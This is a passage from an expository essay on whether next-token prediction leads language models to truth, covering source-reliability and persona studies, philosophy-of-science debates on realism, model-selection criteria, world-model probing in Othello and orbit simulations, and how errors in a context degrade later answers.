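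A predictor can still give correct answers more weight than their frequency when they are in the minority, provided the errors differ from one another. For each problem, Krestnikov gave 86-million-parameter models one correct solution and four with different random errors. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but these models gave it 36.1%, or 31.4% among solutions of equal length.

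### What remains of the compression argument

Krestnikov withdrew three claims from the first version. One was that consistent errors pushed models below chance, which turned out to be an effect of answer length. Another was that there was a preference for truth at every model size. With the corrected measure, the two corpora agree on an effect only at 86 million parameters, and the smaller models give mixed results.

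The third withdrawn claim matters most for the compression argument. It held that a model favours truth more strongly as the false system takes more information to describe. In one test, Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to ten. Pair accuracy rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but the corrected share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In another test, a false rule stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 separate numbers. At 86 million parameters, the right answer's share against the one error that occurred rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, consistent with the compression argument. Its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. The model was failing to predict which error would appear, so the rise in the narrower comparison was not evidence of a stronger preference for truth.

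Krestnikov also ran the right and wrong solutions through gzip, an ordinary file compression program. Across nine conditions, a larger gap in compression between them went with higher pair accuracy, but the relation was not statistically significant. Four of the nine also came from the experiment with several false rules, where extra rules raise pair accuracy whether or not the model has any preference. He now calls compression an interpretation of his results, not something they measure.

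The right answer did beat one consistent false rule, the simplest in the second test, which stored a single number. From the smallest model to the largest, the right answer's share against it was 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6%. Each problem had only one possible error, so splitting among different errors can't explain the result. Krestnikov does not know which property of the rule made the difference. The claim that prediction never filters out a consistent falsehood is therefore too strong even for his own data.

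The experiments also differ greatly from the training of a commercial language model. The largest model had 3.08 billion parameters and was trained on less than half of its corpus, and Krestnikov trained only two copies at each size above 474 million parameters. An older type of network with 413 million parameters scored 51.2% against random errors, barely distinguishable from neutral, so the effect may depend partly on the network's design. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can list the possible errors. In one test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently throughout the corpus. The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they seem not to filter out consistent substitutions in ordinary prose either. The corrected measure doesn't work for random substitutions because there are too many possible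 wrong names.

A false algebra rule that affects only one type of problem contradicts nothing else in the corpus, but many real falsehoods do conflict with other text. An Aristotelian who places the Earth at rest, for example, still has to account for what astronomers observe. In one experiment, Krestnikov added steps that tied each problem to a check in another area, and pair accuracy against consistent errors rose from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest models. He did not measure the corrected share in that experiment, so part of the rise may be another product of the pairwise test. If the result holds up, it would suggest that falsehoods are easier to filter out when they have consequences elsewhere in the text.

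### Sources that a model can recognise

Krestnikov's corpora gave the models no way to tell who had written a solution. Real documents have letterheads, layouts and writing styles that a predictor can use to tell sources apart. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models learn to separate truth from falsehood this way, without labels. No source is right about everything, but sources that tend to be right may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts, and a model can group them into a "persona". Once a text seems to come from a truthful persona, the model can continue it truthfully, even on a subject it has never seen that source write about.

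Joshi and colleagues tested the idea in an artificial world of arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and every equation began with the name of the agent that had produced it. In one version of the world, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. They then showed the model new agents using three of the four operators and tested it on the fourth. The model predicted true answers for agents that had been truthful on the first three operators and false answers for those that had not.

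In the other version, each original agent was right about a different pair of operators, so there was no truthful group. The corpus still contained the true meaning of every operator, but the model now predicted false answers for the most truthful of the new agents, because the original agent that most resembled it had been wrong about the fourth operator. The model needed some feature that connected true statements with one another, as well as the true statements themselves.

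Joshi and colleagues found something similar in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. Fine-tuning it on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised the share of truthful answers to other, unrelated questions from 39.0% to 74.4%, as judged by another model. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 9.8%. Human judges gave lower figures but saw the same pattern. Fine-tuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets did not improve truthfulness, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

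Alpaca could hardly have learned about the weather from a question about blood types, so the training must have changed something more general, though it may not have taught the model to grasp truth. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve by learning to contradict the question. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 30.7%. The arithmetic world also made the task easier than real text does, because it named the agent explicitly and its truthful agents agreed on nearly everything.

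A recognisable source can also affect how much a model learns from later documents. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements linking made-up aliases to famous people. Each statement began with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Statements with the first string matched the questions and answers elsewhere in the data. For example, if one linked an alias to Cleopatra, the answers about that alias fitted Cleopatra. Statements with the second string never matched the other data. The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, without any questions. Its answers about the new aliases showed that it had learned more from statements with the first string.

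The difference was small and was noticeable only in models of about a billion parameters or more. In a more direct test that asked for the name behind an alias, the model did even better with a string it had never seen than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. "Reliable" in this experiment means only that a source agreed with the other training documents, so the model would have treated a source that agreed with a mistaken corpus the same way.

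### Style, majority and repetition

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, looked for such habits in models already trained on much of the web. They invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of them in different styles. A woman might be born in Nanjing in the newspaper-style version and in Paris in the novel-style one. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions, then tested which set of facts it gave the higher probability in short, plain sentences. Each fact had exactly one rival, so the splitting problem does not arise.

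| Styles compared | How often the first style's facts had the higher probability |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The facts were all invented, so neither version was true. The model favoured newspapers over novels even when the test sentences were written like a novel, which suggests that it wasn't just matching styles. The preference for newspapers over social media also grew with model size in another family of models. On real text this habit would often help, since newspapers are more reliable than novels about where people were born, but it would also favour a hoax that looks like a newspaper report.

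Li and colleagues think the preference comes from agreement with the rest of the data. They tested this by adding neutrally written biographies of other people that supported either the newspaper versions or the novel versions. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the neutral texts supported both equally, and reversed when they supported the novels by nine to one. Invented newspaper names could acquire a good or bad reputation in the same way. These results all come from fine-tuning, so it is plausible but still a conjecture that the original preference arose this way during pretraining.

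Conflicts also arise after training, when a system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that a coherent false passage in the prompt almost always overrides the answer a model learned in training, even on simple facts such as a country's capital or who wrote a book. When the retrieved documents disagree with one another, their apparent sources have some effect on which claim the model favors. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured these source preferences using invented sources and found that repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse them. They also developed a method that cut this repetition effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

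Contradictory documents can all be true when their authors write them. Text from 2020 names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, while later text names Rishi Sunak. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) uses this example and warns that a model trained on such a corpus may answer at random or give the most frequent name. The model would have to learn how the answer depends on the date. Learning which newspapers are reliable would not help, because a reliable newspaper from 2020 names Johnson.

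## When accurate prediction reveals the underlying facts

An astronomical table lists the planets' positions on each date but contains no description of gravity. A predictor that continues the table accurately may have learned the law behind it or some other way to get the positions right. Philosophers of science had a similar debate long before language models existed, about whether a theory that predicts well must be at least roughly true.

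### The argument from success

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument that accurate prediction must reveal the underlying facts. He wrote in 1975 that scientific realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. For example, engineers build lasers using theories about electrons. If nothing like an electron existed, it would be an enormous coincidence that the lasers work, but the theories would explain it if they were roughly true.

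Realists put most weight on novel predictions, because anyone can adjust a theory to fit what is already known. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position on the first night of his search.

A formula with no known mechanism can also predict new observations accurately. Bode's law, from 1772, puts the planets at 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with n = 0 for Venus and 1 for the Earth. As *Why aren't there more AlphaFolds?* recounts, astronomers later found Uranus close to the law's next position beyond Saturn. The formula gives 19.6 for that position, and Uranus is at 19.2.

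Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related argument about text in the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and writes "8633, 89, 97". A predictor that has read only 8633 has to find 89, which is harder than anything the author did. If a model has narrowed the first factor to 25 equally likely primes, its log loss on that factor is ln 25, or 3.22 nats, while a model that can factor the number has zero loss. Log loss therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the model has matched the author's skill.

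This argument extends to facts about nature when the text is a scientific paper. A results section reports how an experiment came out, so a model that predicts the section from the methods has to anticipate the experiment's outcome. Yudkowsky quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

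Readers objected in the comments that this describes the training task, while the essay's title makes a claim about the trained networks. The lowest possible loss is also a poor guide to the loss a limited network will reach. Yudkowsky endorsed a modest reading, that the task keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, and he doesn't expect language models to factor large numbers. The modest reading seems right, but the reward can be tiny. If a trillion tokens of training text include a thousand lines like the one above, learning to factor lowers the average loss by about three billionths of a nat per token, and a network with limited capacity would lower its loss more by learning almost anything else.

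### Rivals that make the same predictions

Bas van Fraassen rejected the realist's conclusion in *The Scientific Image* (1980). His view, constructive empiricism, is that science aims at empirically adequate theories, meaning theories whose implications about observable things are all true. Someone who accepts a theory needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate, and can remain agnostic about unobservable things such as electrons.

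He also offered a different explanation of success. Mice run from cats because mice that didn't run left no descendants, and this explanation doesn't require a mouse to have a correct theory of cats. Scientists likewise discard theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories predict well. This fits a trained network almost literally, since pretraining adjusts the weights only to lower the loss. Realists reply that selection explains why scientists hold successful theories but not why those theories succeed. Similarly, a club's rule of admitting only swimmers explains why all its members can swim, but not what enables any of them to do so.

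Van Fraassen's other argument uses rival theories that fit all the data. Newton held that the centre of the solar system is at rest in absolute space. Another theory could keep all his laws but have the whole solar system drift through absolute space at a constant velocity. Both theories predict the same relative motions, so no observation can favour either. Any possible record has the same probability under both theories, so predictors built on them would have the same log loss, however much data they saw.

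Philosophers call a choice between theories underdetermined when the available evidence fits more than one of them, and some cases are temporary. In Tycho Brahe's system of 1588, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. Seen from the Earth, the planets appear in the same places as in the corresponding Copernican system, so better tables of planetary positions could not have decided between the two. Only the Copernican system implies a yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions, which Friedrich Bessel measured in 1838.

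### A bound on error that leaves the theory open

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every computable process that could have generated its data. Each candidate is a program that outputs probabilities, and a program K bits long starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ. The predictor averages the programs' forecasts by weight and shifts weight towards the programs that have forecast well. Suppose the data come from a process μ whose shortest program has K bits. The mixture M includes that program, so for any text x

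M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷ · μ(x)

and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−ln M(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K · ln 2

The predictor's total extra loss compared with a forecaster who knew the true process from the start is at most K · ln 2. For a process with a 1,000-bit program, the limit is 693 nats for text of any length, or less than 0.0007 nats per token over a million tokens. For binary data, Solomonoff also proved in 1978 that the squared errors in the forecast probabilities add up, on average, to at most half of K · ln 2, or 347 in this example.

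This guarantee holds only if the data come from a computable process. K depends on the programming language, and no computer can run the full predictor. The guarantee also covers only forecasts of data from that process, so it no longer applies if somebody interferes with the process.

The predictor also need not settle on the right theory. Suppose one program encodes Newton's theory with the solar system at rest, and another encodes it with the solar system drifting at constant velocity. Both make the same predictions, so every observation changes their weights by the same factor. If the drifting version takes ten more bits to write, its weight stays at 1/1,024 of the other's forever. Astronomical evidence doesn't affect that ratio, which depends only on how long each program is in the chosen programming language.

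### When the false model predicts better

Finding the truth and predicting well can also conflict when competing models make different predictions. For example, an instrument's readings might have a true mean of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. One model falsely fixes the mean at 0, while the other correctly leaves the mean free and estimates it by averaging the readings.

The true model estimates the mean by averaging the readings, so its expected squared error after n readings is 1/n. After 25 readings that is 0.04, while the false model, which is off by 0.1, has a squared error of 0.01. Compared with forecasting the next reading from the exact mean, the false model loses 0.005 nats and the true model loses 0.020 on average. Their average losses are equal at 100 readings, and with more readings the true model's is lower.

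A forecaster who doesn't know the true mean needs a rule for choosing between the models. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, AIC, takes the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data and subtracts 1 for each number estimated from the data. The subtraction corrects for a flexible model's tendency to fit noise. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought the criterion to philosophers in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). On their account, simplicity matters because it helps prediction, and a scientist can reasonably forecast with a simple model she knows to be false. The theorem behind AIC assumes that new data come from the same source as the old, and that the estimates scatter around their best values in roughly a bell curve.

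The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half of ln n from the log-likelihood for each estimated number, so its penalty grows with the number of readings, n. In the example, AIC selects the model with an estimated mean, over the one with the mean fixed at zero, when the average reading is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. The threshold for BIC is √(ln n) standard errors. A standard error is the typical error of the average, here 1/√n. The table gives the probability that each criterion selects the model with an estimated mean, calculated from these thresholds.

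| Readings | AIC, true mean 0.1 | BIC, true mean 0.1 | AIC, true mean 0 | BIC, true mean 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21% | 11% | 16% | 7% |
| 100 | 35% | 13% | 16% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 70% | 16% | 1% |

If the true mean is exactly 0, AIC still selects a model that estimates the mean instead of fixing it at 0 in 16% of cases, even with unlimited data. BIC's error rate falls to zero, a property statisticians call consistency. But AIC's worst-case prediction error shrinks at the fastest possible rate as data accumulate.

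Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no selection method can have both properties. In the example, a method that avoids false alarms in the long run must require a gap that keeps growing in standard errors, so some nonzero true means will always be too small to pass. With 1,000 readings and a true mean two standard errors from zero, BIC fixes the mean at 0 nearly three times in four, and its squared error is then four times that of the sample average. With a million readings and a true mean three standard errors from zero, BIC fixes the mean at 0 about as often, and its squared error is then nine times that of the sample average. Yang also showed that averaging over the models with Bayesian weights doesn't avoid the problem.

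The result concerns the worst case over all possible truths at each sample size. The prospects are better for any one fixed truth. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (Ding, Tarokh and Yang, 2018) proposes a criterion for time series that combines benefits of both. The prospects can also be worse if neither model is true. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression models in which BIC becomes almost certain to pick the smaller model even though the larger one predicts new data better.

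### A game board inside a network

Since 2022 researchers have studied the question in networks whose training data they control completely. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on transcripts of games of Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's trapped discs. The transcripts recorded only the square of each move. The network received no rules or picture of the board, yet it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy.

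To look for a board inside the network, the team trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input and output the contents of a square. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that the probes misclassified 26.2% of squares in an untrained network and 1.7% in the trained one. The simplest kind, linear probes, did hardly better than chance at telling black from white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got linear probes to work by labelling each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. The network had a usable record of the board, but it encoded discs relative to the current player, not by colour as the team had expected. Later work summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) found that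 the network first updates this record and then uses it to predict the legal moves.

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models' error rates for the next move were below 0.1% after training on the full set of artificial games, and rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row.

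Othello is a favourable case for the realist because the legal moves depend on the board, the transcripts contain no mistakes, and there are far too many possible games to memorise.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Finding a board in a network's activity doesn't show that the network will use the board for anything new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by examining a network's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several fit its data. They mainly studied planetary motion. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) quotes Vafa's reason for the choice: Kepler and Newton both predicted orbits well, but Newton's ideas also worked on new problems.

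A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on ten million simulated solar systems, became very accurate at predicting planets' positions. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming each planet stays where it is.

They then created 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples. The label of each example was a simple function of the planet's state in Newton's theory (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined how the copies labelled new points. If the network relied on Newtonian states, its copies would consistently give similar labels to points with similar states. Instead, the copies often gave similar labels to points with very different states, and different labels to points with similar states.

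In a more direct test, they trained the network further to output the force on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the team gave the true states to a simple learner that copies the answers from the two most similar examples, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

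A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network might have had no way to infer the masses. To partly address this problem, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from every test system in the training data, and in a separate check they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. The results were still poor, and the second check produced the formula m₁/eʳ.

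They also gave three commercial language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) positions from five solar systems, with the force filled in at 10 of 450 points. The models mostly failed to fill in the rest, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Enough of the board to predict

Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to Othello, this time giving each board position a random label of 0 or 1. The table shows how a transformer did with and without first learning to predict moves, and its accuracy on three ordinary questions about the board. In the first two rows, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative guess.

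| Test | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different labels for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Whether black has more discs along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But pretraining made it no better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Four other types of network became better at treating identical boards alike after pretraining, but they also became worse at telling different boards apart.

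The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if those boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the whole board, its reconstruction often had some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves. Training on prediction had taught the network the distinctions that affect the next move better than the ones that don't.

The lower rows of the table are evidence against a stronger conclusion. Pretraining raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the question of which colour leads, so the network must have learned a good deal about the discs. A record of individual squares makes counting easy but may not help much in learning an arbitrary label for a whole board, which could explain why the two kinds of test give different results. The results show that the network does not generalise from the full board by default, which is compatible with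 the probes having found a representation of the board.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford attribute much of the failure on orbits to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the network began with no information about which tokens were adjacent. It had to learn, for example, that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had only partly learned which positions are neighbours. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

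Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding a little noise to the inputs to keep small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions each network received. Given 100 positions, the network encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 means that a linear probe recovers the quantity exactly) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9). Given only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). They call the first a Keplerian model and the second a Newtonian one.

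The Keplerian model predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Similarly, the false mean of 0 had the lower error at 25 readings. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the network with the poorer representation of the force. The researchers had to restrict the network's input to get the Newtonian model, and they chose the restriction because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two successive positions.

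The Keplerian network is still right about these orbits, because the simulation has a single planet moving around a fixed sun, and its path is an ellipse. Kepler's laws and Newton's give the same positions for such a planet, so the data could not have distinguished between them. Liu and colleagues tested for the force with probes but did not repeat the transfer test, so it is still unknown whether their Newtonian network would apply the force to a new problem.

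### Facts that follow from other facts

In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) tested whether a good predictor fills in what its data imply. They used artificial worlds with 1,024 states and a few actions that move between them. In one world, "right" always undoes "left", so if "left" leads from state 1 to state 2, "right" leads from 2 to 1. They withheld 5% of the moves, choosing only ones that follow from the rule and the other 95%.

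In the usual training method, the networks received every state along a two-step path and predicted the next one. They learned the moves they were trained on but did no better than chance on the withheld ones. Detkov and Thomson then hid the middle state of the same paths from the input, so the networks had to work through two actions on their own. Average accuracy on the withheld moves rose to 96% for three kinds of rule: one action undoes another, the order of two actions doesn't matter, or one action equals two others in sequence. Under both methods, the networks failed on worlds where repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

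Presumably a network that always sees the current state can memorise each move as a separate fact, and hiding the state makes this harder. Memorising also came first in the "left" and "right" world, where the network had learned all the visible moves after 1,200 training steps but took about 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right.

Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters on facts about renamed people. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" got about 1% of the implied facts right. Wording that skipped the middle person ("Dana's parent's parent is Vera") raised this to 73% for grandparents and 45% for predecessors and successors. Neither wording taught the models to infer that Dana is Ines's child. The grandparent figure may overstate how well the method works, because the training sentences come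 close to stating the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed that shortcut in an artificial world, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%.

A network trained on two-step paths correctly predicted 95% of withheld moves that followed directly from moves it had seen, but only 49% of those that required it to infer another withheld move first. Training on four-step paths raised the 49% to 95%. How far a network works out the consequences of its data therefore depends partly on how its trainers set up the prediction problem.

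### What makes prediction settle the matter

Prediction can identify the true account when rival accounts make different predictions about the data. In the instrument example, a model with the mean fixed at 0.1 gains 0.005 nats per reading over one with the mean fixed at 0. After 1,000 readings, the expected gain is 5 nats, or odds of about 150 to 1. If two accounts always make the same predictions about the readings, the gain stays at zero however many readings are taken, and only a different kind of data can distinguish them.

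For orbits, that means more varied solar systems. The simulated planets in both studies didn't pull on one another, so ellipses were enough to predict their orbits. Real planets do pull on one another, and Le Verrier found Neptune because Uranus strayed from its calculated path. A predictor trained on strongly interacting planets would be less accurate if it learned only ellipses. Something closer to Newton's law would improve its predictions, though the experiments with hidden states suggest that this may not be enough to make the predictor learn it.

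Interventions can distinguish between explanations that predict the same observations. A barometer falls before a storm. If nobody has tampered with the barometer, someone who thinks the falling needle causes the storm will forecast as well as someone who thinks low air pressure causes both. Turning the needle by hand would show which of them is right. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* reports that Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in a language model trained on New York taxi journeys. The model gave usable routes, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from it contained flyovers and connections that don't exist. When they introduced closures and diversions, the model produced impossible routes.

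A language model performs no experiments during pretraining, but its training text describes many. The results sections of experimental papers record what happened when somebody intervened, so text carries more causal information than a log of taxi journeys. The model still depends on the accuracy of these reports, which cover only the interventions that people tried and wrote up.

Testing a predictor outside the range of its training data can expose a false rule that fits well within that range. For example, physics students learn to treat the force that pulls a pendulum back as proportional to its angle. This overstates the force by about 0.1% at 5 degrees and by 21% at 60 degrees. A network trained only on small swings could learn the false rule with almost no added error. Akaike's theorem and Solomonoff's bound don't apply to the larger swings, because both cover only new data from the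 same source as the training data.

Passing such a test is stronger evidence for a rule when a false rule would be less likely to pass. Bode's law closely predicted Uranus's distance from the Sun, but it put the next planet at 38.8 times the Earth's distance, and Neptune is at 30.1.

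## How one model represents many speakers

The moves in an Othello transcript depend on a board that the transcript never shows. In the same way, the words in a document depend on a writer whose knowledge, opinions and aims the document mostly leaves out. Training therefore rewards a network for picking up clues about the writer.

### The formula for a hidden speaker

Let z stand for a possible speaker, including what that speaker believes and wants. The probability of the next word is then a sum over everyone who might have written the text so far:

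P(next word | text) = Σ P(z | text) · P(next word | text, z)

Here P(next word | text, z) is the chance that speaker z would continue with that word, and P(z | text) is the weight that z gets. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to P(z) · P(text | z). A speaker therefore gets more weight the more common such speakers are in the corpus and the more likely they would be to write the text so far. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the sum as an integral and call base models "persona mixture models".

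The formula describes the best forecast, not the workings of the network, which never receives a list of speakers.

The two equally common sources described earlier are right 95% and 45% of the time, or 70% overall. Suppose one of them has answered every question on a list, and its answers are independent of one another once the source is fixed. If the first answer is right, the reliable source's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.475/0.700, or 0.679. The chance that the next answer is right becomes 0.679 × 0.95 + 0.321 × 0.45, or 0.789. If the first answer is wrong, the weight falls to 0.025/0.300, or 0.083, and the chance that the next answer is right falls to 0.492.

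| Answers so far | Weight on the reliable source | Chance that the next answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% |
| One right | 68% | 79% |
| One wrong | 8% | 49% |
| Two right | 82% | 86% |
| One right, one wrong | 16% | 53% |
| Two wrong | 1% | 45% |
| Ten right, then one wrong | 99% | 95% |

A good predictor therefore answers worse after a mistake, even though it still has the information needed to identify the right answer. It uses that information to assign the right answer a probability of exactly 49%. In this example, a wrong answer divides the odds that the source is reliable by 11, while a right answer multiplies them by only about 2.1, so it takes more than three right answers to offset one wrong answer.

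When the model generates the list itself, its own answers become the evidence about the speaker. If software draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, average accuracy across lists stays at 70% however long they get. But about half of the lists end up close to 95% accuracy and half close to 45%, depending mostly on the first few draws.

Now suppose each question has only one possible wrong answer, and the software always picks the more probable of the two answers. The model then gets every question right. But if a user puts one wrong answer at the top of the list, the wrong answer to the next question becomes slightly more probable than the right one (51% against 49%), so the software picks it. This makes the speaker look even less reliable, and every later answer is wrong too.

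### Mistakes in the history

Real models do get worse after mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

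The team then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't count twice. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length also reduced accuracy on its own. Errors in the history still reduced accuracy in larger models, but not in thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

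Sinha and colleagues suggest that models behave this way because most of their training consists of predicting the likeliest continuation. The experiment with planted errors fits the hidden-speaker formula well. However, the formula doesn't explain why accuracy falls when a model continues from its own output. An ideal predictor sampling its own answers would keep the same average accuracy, so something must add errors that the speaker would not have made. One plausible source is the network's own arithmetic. If it makes a mistake, that mistake then counts as evidence of a careless speaker when the network predicts the next step.

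*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in harder reasoning. Across 11 models and 8 tasks, failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10 to 20%, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. The effect remained even when the models were told about the failure or successfully checked the attempts themselves. A person who has just spotted a mistake should be less likely to repeat it, so inference about the speaker probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Some of it may come from copying whatever is in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues consider the problem persistent in current reasoning systems, so the immunity of thinking models may not extend far beyond simple addition.

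### An encyclopedia without a view

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses an imaginary encyclopedia to show how a network could learn about authors from text alone. Three equally large groups of authors write the encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including statements that contradict each other. Each article has a single author and does not state that author's type.

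Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles of ten statements each and used it to generate new articles. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the proportions in the corpus. A linear probe on the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. The internal state also affected the output, since the network generated A-type output 89% of the time when Andreas initialized that state to its average over A-type articles.

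So each article expresses a definite view, but the articles contradict one another. Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a language model as a whole to have a belief about any statement, and that beliefs exist only for the author the model is representing in a given context. This follows for the encyclopedia, but the encyclopedia is an extreme case. Its world contains no evidence that could settle whether the A-type or the B-type authors are right, so the network could not learn whom to trust. Real text contains a great deal of such evidence, and a network trained on it could in principle represent both what each author believes and what is true.

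Andreas claims more broadly that language models sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then shape the text roughly as a writer's own intentions would. A 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues supports both parts of this claim for one simple intention. They trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network separated positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy, and fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network produce praise or complaint.

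For beliefs, Andreas gives examples from a version of GPT-3. In one, Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model has Pat predict that both will fall at the same rate. If the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat predict that the ball will land first, and adds that this is incorrect. The same model makes a true prediction and a false one about the same event, to suit each description of Pat.

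The speaker's apparent aims also affect how truthful a model's answers are. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, a standard prompt gave about 38% truthful answers. A prompt attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one filled with conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. The weights were the same each time, so the network presumably held some of the relevant facts even when its answers were mostly false. With the professor prompt, 42% of the answers were still wrong, and it is unclear from these results how many of those errors came from missing knowledge.

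Andreas calls all this an approximation. In another GPT-3 output, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet she always made it for them as a child. No coherent speaker would write that, so the network failed to represent one in this case. Such errors have become much rarer as models have improved since 2022, but the examples still show that a model can produce fluent text without consistently representing its author.

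### Simulators and simulacra

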